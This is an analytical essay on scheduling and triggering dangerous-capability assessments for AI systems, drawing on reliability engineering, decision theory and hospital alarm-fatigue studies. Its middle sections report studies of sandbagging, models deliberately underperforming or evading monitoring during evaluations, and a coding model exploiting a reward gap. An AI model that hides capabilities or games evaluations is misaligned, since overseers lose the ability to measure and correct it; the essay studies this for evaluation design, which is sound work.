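SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to the reliability of safety equipment, gives an example. A shutdown valve closes in every routine test, but in a real emergency the pressure in the pipe is much higher and the motor is too weak to close the valve. Testing the valve weekly instead of yearly would not reveal the fault.

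Engineers handle this by dividing faults into those a test can reveal and those it cannot. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add up the average time each kind stays hidden. A fault the test can reveal stays hidden for about half the interval between tests. The others stay hidden until an emergency or an overhaul exposes them, however often the device is tested. In one of their examples, the test can reveal 80% of faults, tests are a year apart and overhauls are ten years apart. By their formula, the 20% of faults the test cannot reveal account for about 71% of the time the device is broken without anyone knowing.

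For an AI system, the nearest thing to an overhaul is a redesigned assessment with new methods. Let *b* be the share of crossings that the current assessment cannot find, and let *R* be the number of weeks between redesigns. Suppose that the assessment always finds the other crossings, and that each redesign finds whatever the old methods missed. The average delay is then

(1 − *b*)*T*/2 + *bR*/2

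and the best testing interval is

*T* = √(2*c*₁ / (*r* *c*₂ (1 − *b*)))

If *b* is 0.5, the best interval is about 6.3 weeks, compared with 4.5 weeks for a perfect test. In the example with independent misses, the assessment also found half of all crossings, but the best interval was 2.6 weeks. The interval is longer here because each assessment has less to find. A maker that knows its tests miss half of all crossings therefore needs to know why they miss them before it can decide whether to test more or less often.

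If the maker redesigns its assessment once a year, the blind spot adds an average of 13 weeks per crossing, or $130 million. Redesigning it every six months would save half of that. Testing every 3.2 weeks instead of every 6.3 would save only about $8 million and cost more than $15 million in extra assessments. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2024 when it lengthened its testing interval, partly to leave time for better tests.

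The model by Bova and colleagues is close to the case of a shared blind spot. In their simulations, repeating the same test on an unchanged system gives the same result. New information comes from new tests, or from a system that has become capable enough to pass harder ones.

### Evidence that tests share misses

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many misses are shared across assessments. One cause is weak elicitation, where evaluators do not give the system what it needs to show its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, cites work by METR in which differences in elicitation changed the results of some agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that a published score combines the model's ability with the quality of its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps.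 A maker that uses the same poor scaffold in every assessment will understate the system's ability each time.

The computing budget is another shared setting. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Average scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. On two software benchmarks and one medical benchmark, average scores rose by about one point or less. The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. A tight budget can therefore cause misses in several areas at once, but it does not affect every test.

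The hacking results are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still solving more tasks as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped there would have underestimated the abilities of all ten, and a second assessment with the same limit would probably have done so too.

Newer models also made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. If a system keeps learning, a test with a budget that was adequate for last year's version may therefore miss more of this year's ability. The detection probability would then fall even though the maker kept the same schedule and tests.

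Some misses are still due to luck, and repeating the test helps with those. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, scores rose by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where they measured this. But on FrontierMath and the medical benchmark, three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain. Splitting a fixed budget across separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works step by step in a lasting environment, such as a computer system. Many hacking tasks are like this, so a few long tests may find more than many short ones.

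Sandbagging, in which a system deliberately underperforms, could cause misses that are even harder to fix by repeating the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could recognise it. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide some of their ability. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly classified the remaining three as sandbagging. Several methods failed on the same model, so a maker cannot assume that different tests will miss independently.

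In a second phase, the evaluators could also train the models. Brief training on the test task, with as little as one correct demonstration, restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The evaluators still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a model is sandbagging, but it matters less in a full assessment, where the maker needs to know what the system can do and doesn't need to know why it did worse before.

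The experiment was small, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to. Training on other tasks did not work, so evaluators would need a correct demonstration of the hazardous task itself. They would also need permission to train the model, which outside evaluators may not have.

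Some evidence suggests that commercial models can underperform on purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did so to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. How often it behaved deceptively depended heavily on the goals in its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. These results show that the models have this ability, but not how often they would use it in an ordinary assessment. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

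Repeated tests might still help to expose sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) uses a mathematical model to develop a statistical test intended to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability, based on a series of scores. If this worked on real systems, a series of assessments could be informative even when each one missed the capability.

A maker that keeps old versions of its system can investigate why its assessments missed a crossing. Suppose a version passed five assessments, and a new method then shows it had crossed the threshold before the first of them. The maker can run the old assessment on that version several more times. If some runs find the capability, the earlier misses were partly due to chance, and testing more often would help. If none do, the old assessment probably can't detect the capability, and the maker should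 use the new method on its current system at once, even if that system hasn't changed since it last passed.

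## When a warning sign justifies an early test: a coding assistant updated every day

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to what the maker sees between assessments. If a system that failed a simple hacking exercise in March completes ten such exercises in April, waiting until June for the next full assessment looks careless. Most warning signs are weaker, so the maker needs a way to decide which ones justify an unplanned test.

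### A new version every few hours

Composer, Cursor's coding model, can change too fast for anyone to assess every version. If Cursor kept up its top pace of one version every five hours, it would release about 1,750 a year, and fully assessing them all would cost $1.75 billion at an illustrative $1 million each. Cursor described this rapid retraining in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Cursor product is now called Grok Build.

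Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, has an even shorter cycle. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

The measured gains from this kind of training are modest. In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But small gains can add up, and the model is already strong. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports a comparison of coding agents in which Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings. Skill at writing software overlaps with skill at breaking into it, so such a model could conceivably cross a hacking threshold between two full assessments. There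 is no public evidence that Composer has.

A maker therefore needs a quick probe to help it decide when a full assessment is worth running. It could add a short set of hacking exercises to the automated checks it already runs on each version. Ordinary usage figures can also serve as a probe. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the training process did not penalise it for code it never wrote. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and corrected the reward.

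### What information is worth

"Information Value Theory" (1966), by Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, explains how to put a price on information. In his example, a company bids for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. The company would pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid in advance, because it could then bid just below that figure, or stay out if the price would not cover its expenses. The value of the information is the profit the company expects if it can learn the figure before bidding, minus the profit it expects if it can't.

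If the company had already submitted a bid it could not change, the same information would be worth nothing. More generally, information has no value when every result would lead to the same choice. If a maker will run a full assessment next Monday regardless of what its probe shows, it gains nothing from reading the probe on Friday.

Some recent work applies this idea to AI testing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that people who build tests for dangerous capabilities first specify which decisions depend on the results. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) calculates the value of information for businesses considering an AI trial, and recommends against a trial that costs more than its findings are worth unless there is another stated reason to run it. The work closest to the retesting problem is *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), which studies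 how often a firm should check an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Its subject is reliability, and nobody appears to have published a similar calculation for hazardous capabilities.

### The bar for an early test

Let *p* be the probability that the system has already crossed the threshold, and let *C* be the cost of a full assessment. Let *L* be the harm the maker avoids by finding a crossing now instead of at the next scheduled assessment.

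An early test costs *C* whatever it finds. It pays off only if a crossing has happened, which has probability *p*, and the test finds it, which has probability *s*. The expected benefit is therefore *p* × *s* × *L*, and the maker should test early when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the value that *p* must exceed. In the illustrative case, *C* is $1 million and *L* is $10 million for each week until the next scheduled assessment. Suppose *s* is 0.8.

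| Weeks until the next scheduled assessment | Harm avoided by finding a crossing now | Bar for an early test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $120 million | 1.0% |
| 8 | $80 million | 1.6% |
| 4 | $40 million | 3.1% |
| 2 | $20 million | 6.3% |
| 1 | $10 million | 12.5% |

Twelve weeks before the scheduled test, an early test is worth running if there is at least a 1-in-96 chance that the system has crossed the threshold, but one week before, the chance must be at least one in eight. An event trigger should therefore become less sensitive as the scheduled date approaches. Suppose a maker gives its system a new tool and estimates a 3% chance that the tool has pushed it over the threshold. That chance justifies a full assessment if the next one is eight weeks away, but not if it is two weeks away.

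Cursor trains Tab with the same kind of threshold. In the company's simplified example, the model gains 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets zero if it makes no suggestion. A suggestion raises the expected score if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A well-trained model will therefore make some suggestions that users reject almost three times out of four.

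Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reaches a similar rule for deciding when to retrain a forecasting model. A company should retrain when the probability that conditions have changed exceeds the cost of needless retraining divided by the cost of using an outdated model. Katz contrasts this with control charts, which signal a change when a model's errors are statistically unusual. Under Katz's rule, the more an outdated model would cost, the less unusual a reading needs to be to justify retraining.

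Katz also warns that the rule is less useful when retraining is almost continuous, because there is no longer a separate decision to make each time. That limit matters less for retesting, because a full assessment is still a large, separate expense even though Composer's updates are nearly continuous. Katz's other warning, that some organisations cannot estimate the cost of being late, does apply to retesting, and it applies equally to a fixed schedule.

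In the table, the scheduled assessment goes ahead even if the maker has just run an early one. A maker might instead restart the clock after every full assessment. An early test in the last week then costs less, because it replaces one the maker was about to pay for, but it also leaves a longer gap before the next. On a twelve-week schedule, restarting the clock makes the bar rise from about 5% with four weeks to go to about 6.5% in the last week, instead of from 3.1% to 12.5%.

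An event trigger also needs to cover more than the changes a firm records itself. The agent in Zhang and Esposito's study received three logged updates in five months. The largest jump in its measured reliability came in late May, about seven weeks after the most recent update, so a trigger based only on the firm's change log would have missed it. Nothing in the log explained the jump. The supplier of the underlying model might have altered it without notice, someone might have changed a setting without logging it, or the mix of interviews might have shifted.

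Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The estimate's range is 1 to 21 weeks, so it is only a rough guide even for this agent.

### A probe with mostly false alarms

Suppose a maker runs a full assessment every twelve weeks and ran the last one four weeks ago. At a weekly risk of 1%, the probability of a crossing since then is 3.9%. That is already above the 1.6% bar, so the maker should test at once even without a warning sign. A twelve-week interval is too long on the illustrative figures, though a maker might be stuck with it because qualified testers are scarce.

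The maker also has a probe. Its *hit rate*, the chance of an alarm if the system has crossed, is 0.7, and its *false-alarm rate*, the chance of an alarm if the system has not, is 0.1. Imagine 10,000 makers in the same position:

- In 394 cases the system has crossed. The probe raises an alarm in 276 of them and stays silent in 118.
- In 9,606 cases it has not crossed. The probe raises a false alarm in 961 of them and stays silent in 8,645.

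Of the 1,237 alarms, 276 are true, so an alarm raises the probability of a crossing from 3.9% to 22%. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 1.3% (118 out of 8,763), just below the bar for testing. The maker should therefore test after an alarm and can otherwise wait.

Without the probe, the maker would test in every case. With it, the maker skips the test 88% of the time, which saves $0.88 million on average. But in 118 of 10,000 cases, the maker skips the test when the system has crossed the threshold. Each of those tests would have avoided $64 million of harm on average (0.8 × $80 million), so skipping them costs about $0.76 million averaged over all cases. One reading is therefore worth the difference, about $0.12 million. A perfect probe would be worth $0.96 million, because the maker could safely skip the test in the 96% of cases without a crossing.

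A probe as expensive as a run of PaperBench, at about $9,500, would easily be worth using once in this position. Using it on every new version of Composer for eight weeks would take about 270 runs and cost $2.6 million, so a maker may also need to limit how often it runs probes.

About 78% of this probe's alarms are false, so a manager might want a stricter one. The next table compares the probe with two other settings, also invented.

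| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false | Chance of a crossing after silence | Value of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 49% | 2.1% | $0 |
| Original | 70% | 10% | 78% | 1.3% | $0.12 million |
| Loose | 90% | 30% | 89% | 0.6% | $0.42 million |

The strict probe is worthless here, even though half of its alarms are true. When it is silent, the chance of a crossing is still 2.1%, which is above the bar, so the maker would have to test anyway. If the maker trusted the silence and waited, it would lose about $0.3 million on average compared with having no probe at all. The original setting is much better despite its false alarms, and the loose one is better still. A more sensitive setting is an improvement here as long as each extra percentage point of hit rate adds no more than about 2.6 points to the false-alarm rate. This assumes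 that people take every alarm as seriously as the first, and experience with hospital monitors gives reason to doubt that.

The same probe has a different use when full assessments are more frequent. Suppose the maker runs one every four weeks, which is close to the best interval for a test with *s* = 0.8. Halfway through the interval, the chance of a crossing is 2%, below the 6.3% needed to justify a test, so the maker would normally wait. An alarm raises the chance to 12% and justifies testing early. A reading is again worth about $0.11 million, but here its value comes from the chance that it will prompt a test the maker would not otherwise have run.

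These figures assume that the scheduled assessment would find and miss exactly the same crossings as an early one, as it would if both had the same blind spot. If misses are independent, the last clean assessment may have overlooked a crossing that the next would find. On the twelve-week schedule, that raises the starting probability from 3.9% to more than 6%. An early test may also catch a crossing that the scheduled one would miss, so the probability needed to justify it falls to about 1.1%. If the original probe shows no warning, the probability of a crossing is still just over 2%, so the maker should test whatever the probe shows, and the $0.12 million falls to zero.

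### When the hit rate is a guess

In the twelve-week example, the original probe has value only if its hit rate is above about 65%. If the maker believes the rate is 70% when it is really 50%, the maker will skip tests it should have run and lose about $0.38 million per reading compared with testing straight away.

Few makers could measure a hit rate that precisely. They would need systems known to have crossed the threshold, such as older models that failed a full assessment or models deliberately trained to have the hazardous skill. If a maker tried its probe on 20 of these and got 14 alarms, the measured rate would be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 88%. With a range that wide, the maker couldn't tell whether the probe was very useful or worse than having none. Capability assessments are more thorough than a probe, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk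 Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how far developers can rely on them when making decisions about risk.

A probe's accuracy can also change without anyone noticing. Zhang and Esposito analysed 2,611 recorded job interviews that human reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer, who joined in May, scored the agent 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague who reviewed the same batches. Raw scores stayed almost flat, but adjusting for differences between reviewers showed that the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation. Many automated probes use an AI model as the judge, and Zhang and Esposito advise treating each new version of a judge as a new reviewer. If a maker switches to a stricter version, a real rise in hacking ability could look like no change. Having the old and new judges score the same outputs for a while would reveal the difference.

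Probes built from a fixed list of questions can also miss problems the list doesn't cover. When the firm tried out changes to its agent before release, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the scores on their nine-part checklist barely moved because it didn't cover what had gone wrong. A hazard probe limited to familiar hacking exercises could similarly miss a new kind of attack.

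A maker can discover what a probe misses only by running some full assessments when the probe has raised no alarm. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) studied a related problem on a smaller scale in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. They used a cheap AI judge to choose which of a model's answers a human should check after an update. A common method sends people mostly the answers the judge is unsure about. As the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, this method needed more human checks, because people rarely checked the judge's confident judgments, which could still be badly wrong. Likewise, a maker that runs full assessments only after alarms will never find out how many crossings its probe has missed. A calendar trigger solves this because it also requires full assessments when there has been no alarm.

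### Reading the same probe hundreds of times

The example used a single reading, but at its top pace Composer would produce about 34 versions a week. A probe with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm on each version would raise more than three false alarms a week. A maker that ran a full assessment after each alarm would be testing constantly. To keep the chance of any false alarm over eight weeks below 10%, the maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 2,500 per reading, and a probe that strict would miss many real crossings.

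Factories faced this problem long before AI companies did, and Walter Shewhart developed control charts in which an alarm depends only on the latest measurement. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that this can cause unacceptable delays when the change is small, and that later methods add up the evidence from many measurements. Albert Shiryaev's method keeps a running probability that the change has already happened and raises the alarm when that probability passes a fixed level. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Shiryaev proved this method exactly optimal when the chance of a change is the same in every period, as in the illustrative case. For a maker with scheduled assessments, the level should not be fixed, because the probability needed to justify an early test rises as the next scheduled one approaches.

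The maker can easily update the probability by hand. Before each reading, it raises the probability slightly to allow for a crossing since the last one. It then converts the probability to odds and multiplies them by 7 after an alarm (0.7/0.1) or by 1/3 after silence (0.3/0.9). The effect of a single false alarm among many silent readings soon fades, but a cluster of alarms raises the probability quickly.

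Adding up evidence helps, but a faint change can still take a long time to detect. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's examples, the average of a noisy measurement rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a graph. Shiryaev's method needs about 500 measurements to detect it. At one reading every five hours, that takes 15 weeks, so a full assessment scheduled every twelve weeks would happen before the method detected the change.

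This arithmetic also assumes that the errors in each reading are independent. If they were, three alarms in a row would raise the probability from 3.9% to about 93%, after 15 hours of Composer updates. But successive versions are nearly the same model, and the maker is probably asking them the same questions. If a badly worded question caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause the next two, and the probability should stay near 22%. The maker can learn more by changing the questions than by repeating them.

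Repeated readings cause a subtler problem if the maker responds to an alarm by rejecting that version and trying the next. Suppose the system has crossed the threshold and the probe misses this 30% of the time, independently for each version. The chance that at least one of the next five versions passes is 83%, and at Composer's top pace those five versions take about a day. The maker would then release a system that is over the threshold but has a clean probe result. After an alarm, the maker should run a full assessment, or at least more probes, before it relies on a clean result from a later version.

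Zhou and colleagues' method sorts each update into improved, worsened or unchanged within a set tolerance, which suits a developer deciding whether to keep an update. But if each version scores a tenth of a point higher on hacking exercises than the one before, every comparison may come out as unchanged, although 300 updates would add 30 points in about nine weeks. A developer looking for a threshold crossing should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment.

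Zhou and colleagues also describe a way to check results as often as the tester likes while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, adjusting the bet as each result arrives. If the claim is true, no bet is favourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however many times the tester looks. A maker could do the same with a probe that it reads after every update. However, months of lost bets before a crossing would leave little money to bet with, so the alarm could come late.

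### When learning early changes nothing

The harm avoided, *L*, depends on the maker acting sooner if it learns sooner. Even if a full assessment takes four weeks and new safeguards take another three, testing early brings the safeguards forward by the full time between the early test and the scheduled one. The benefit disappears if something else fixes the date when the maker can act.

The job-interview firm may have been in that position. Its reviewers produced findings about every two weeks, but the company changed the live agent only on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July, so problems found in early May and late June would both have waited until mid-July for a fix. Zhang and Esposito prove that in their model no evaluation, however accurate, has value if the repair schedule is fixed in advance. They suggest that the firm may have been shorter of repair capacity than of information, although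 it might also have chosen to bundle its changes into a few releases.

A company that can tighten its safeguards only once a quarter should set *L* to zero for any early test that would not change the company's decision at the next quarterly date. It would do better to spend the $1 million on a way to restrict access to the system at short notice. On the illustrative figures, responding a week sooner would save $10 million in the 41% of years that have a crossing, or roughly $4 million a year on average.

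## What frequent false alarms do to the response: evidence from hospital monitors

In the probe example, the only harm from a false alarm was the $1 million the maker spent on an unneeded full assessment. The calculation assumed that people would respond to the tenth alarm as they had to the first, and test just as carefully afterwards. Hospitals have the best data on whether people do this, because bedside monitors sound all day and researchers can film how staff respond.

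### How many alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. One patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of the alarms, so the figure depends heavily on a few difficult patients. Even true alarms rarely required treatment. After excluding one patient whose implanted device was already ending each episode, they counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Only 12 of these alarms were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds that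 would justify treatment, but all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

For this reason, some researchers count "non-actionable" alarms, which include correct alarms that require no response. AI probes can raise such alarms too. A probe may correctly detect an improvement in hacking skill that still leaves the system well below the threshold, and the full assessment that follows is as unnecessary as one triggered by a faulty reading.

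### Whether nurses slow down

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured how staff responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues did not. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward were non-actionable. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the door or window. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

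| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until nurses had answered half | Intensive care: minutes until 90% | Ward: minutes until half | Ward: minutes until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The study was too small to adjust for workload or illness, and some nurses may have been slow because they were busy with another child. The intensive care group with the most non-actionable alarms included only 27 critical alarms.

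A larger study led by Bonafide did adjust for such factors, and found that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. The study covered 38 nurses and 100 children, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers suggested exposure over a longer period may matter more. Nurses with less than a year's experience did respond faster, in 4.4 minutes compared with 8.8 for the others, but experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait.

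Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, also found that frequent alarms did little to slow responses to high-severity ones. They analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. However, a quick confirmation does not prove that anyone checked the patient.

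The evidence that nurses face an enormous number of needless alarms is therefore much stronger than the evidence that recent needless alarms slow their responses. Researchers also rarely define alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts for physicians and found a working definition in only one. They propose identifying it by a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

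### Matching, overload and rare targets

One explanation is that people learn how often an alarm is right and respond about that often. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, and the rest took an all-or-none approach. Matching is a poor strategy when missing a true alarm is far worse than making a needless check. On the illustrative figures, a maker should investigate every alarm, even if each has only a 22% chance of being true.

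Another explanation is overload, where people receive more alarms than they have time to sort. A large number of alarms can then do harm even when the alarms are reliable, which should not happen if people match their response rate to the alarms' reliability.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for signs of overload in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, who had received about 1.6 million on-screen alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, which supports the overload explanation. It also fell by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. This is consistent with matching, since a repeat seldom contains anything new. The number of patients a clinician saw had no effect, and responses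 to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as they would have if clinicians had got used to them. It is not possible to tell from the records whether the clinicians were right to ignore a reminder.

The 2017 nursing study also supports both explanations. Nurses reached a child in 1.2 minutes when the alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms, which suggests they were judging which alarms were likely to be serious. But workload seems to have mattered too, since nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with more than two took 10.6. More accurate alarms would help people who respond according to how likely an alarm is to be serious, while overloaded people need fewer alarms.

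Both explanations concern the decision to respond, but other research examines the quality of the examination, which is closer to the detection probability *s*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a session where half the cases were positive, and missed 12%.

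The later session was a laboratory exercise, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But laboratory experiments that varied only the rarity of the target show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. A very sensitive trigger could similarly lead a capability team to miss more threshold crossings, because almost all of the team's assessments would find nothing.

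### How less careful tests change the best trigger

In the twelve-week example, the original probe raises a true alarm in 2.76% of cases, and finding the crossing then avoids $80 million of harm. After subtracting the cost of the full assessments and about $9,500 for the probe, the maker gains an average of $1.63 million per reading compared with never testing early. If repeated false alarms make the assessments less careful and *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the gain drops to $0.97 million.

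That fall is hypothetical and steeper than the one in the mammogram study. A fall in the same proportion as the radiologists' would lower *s* from 0.8 to about 0.64 and leave a gain of $1.27 million.

The next table gives the gain for the three probe settings from the earlier example. In the last column, the assessments are careful, but managers approve a full assessment for only a fraction of alarms, equal to the fraction that are true.

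| Setting | Share of alarms that are false | Gain if *s* = 0.8 | Gain if *s* = 0.5 | Gain if managers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 49% | $1.21 million | $0.74 million | $0.61 million |
| Original | 78% | $1.63 million | $0.97 million | $0.36 million |
| Loose | 89% | $1.94 million | $1.09 million | $0.20 million |

If *s* is the same for every setting, the loose one is best. But the loose setting produces three times as many false alarms as the original. If those extra alarms lower *s* to 0.5, while *s* stays at 0.8 under the original setting, the loose setting yields $1.09 million, compared with $1.63 million for the original. The loose setting stays ahead only if its *s* stays above about 0.69. A maker that assumed *s* was fixed would therefore have made its trigger too sensitive. If managers match, the order reverses and the strict setting is best.

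Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, reached a similar result for weather warnings. The standard rule is to issue a warning when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the loss they prevent, a threshold with the same form as the bar for an early test. Roulston and Smith added a public that complies less as false alarms increase. In one case where precautions cost 1% of the loss, the best threshold rose from 1% to about 30%, and using the higher threshold cut expected costs by more than half. When events were rare and the public was very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because forecasters are seldom certain enough to persuade such people. The size of the effect depends on how quickly compliance falls, which they say is poorly understood.

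A written trigger that obliges the maker to run a full assessment after every alarm prevents managers from matching their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, but it can't ensure that testers work carefully. The same testers probably run the scheduled assessments too, where carelessness could lower *s*, the chance that an assessment detects a crossing. On a twelve-week schedule with independent misses, a fall in *s* from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the average detection delay from 9 weeks to 18, which adds $90 million to the cost of each crossing.

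### From hospital wards to capability teams

An AI company's testers have a far lighter alarm workload than nurses do. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working hours reacting to alarms. A maker that reads the loose probe once in each twelve-week cycle would get about 1.2 false alarms a year. A company that watches several models for several hazards might have dozens of triggers a year, which is still too few for testers to start ignoring them.

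Rare alarms can also lose their effect. Most people seldom receive a tornado warning, yet *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false.

Security analysts are a closer comparison, because they investigate alarms about possible attacks on computer networks. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked two groups to judge simulated alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms worked more slowly, and more of the alarms it accepted as real were false, partly because it was shown more false alarms to begin with. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught, the measure most like *s*. This is mildly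 reassuring for AI testers, but the experiment was too short to show how a year of fruitless investigations would affect a team.

For a capability team, lost time is probably the bigger problem. If each full assessment takes one team four weeks, a dozen false alarms in a year take up 48 weeks. That leaves little time to build better tests, a concern Anthropic raised when it lengthened its testing interval.

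The decision rule should include the cost of this lost time. The loose setting earns $0.30 million more per reading than the original but causes 0.19 more false alarms. Its advantage disappears if each false alarm displaces work worth more than about $1.6 million, on top of the $1 million for the assessment. That is plausible, because raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 was worth about $41 million in the earlier example of an imperfect test, so postponing the research behind such an improvement could be very expensive.

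### Remedies and their limits

A maker can grade its alerts, so that a weak alarm leads to a few days of targeted testing and a strong one to a full assessment. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a systematic review, considers alerts graded by risk and alerts sent to pharmacists instead of doctors. But people may neglect the lower grades. In the Swedish emergency departments, a quarter of low-severity alarms went unconfirmed for nearly 15 minutes or longer. A maker should therefore set a deadline for responding to weak alarms too.

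A second probe can also filter out false alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so delaying the sound briefly would have prevented most of them. AI makers can use a longer delay, because a day's wait for a second reading matters little compared with eight weeks of undetected harm.

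Whether a second reading should be able to cancel the full assessment depends on the schedule. Suppose one probe raises an alarm and a different probe, with the same accuracy and independent errors, does not. If the next scheduled assessment is eight weeks away, the chance of a crossing is still 8.7%, far above the 1.6% at which testing becomes worthwhile, so the maker should test anyway. Requiring both probes to agree would reduce the gain from $1.63 million to about $1.20 million, which would be worthwhile only if the extra false alarms from using one probe would make the team much less careful. Halfway through a four-week schedule, the second probe's result lowers the chance to 4.5%, below the 6.3% needed to justify testing at that point, so the maker can wait.

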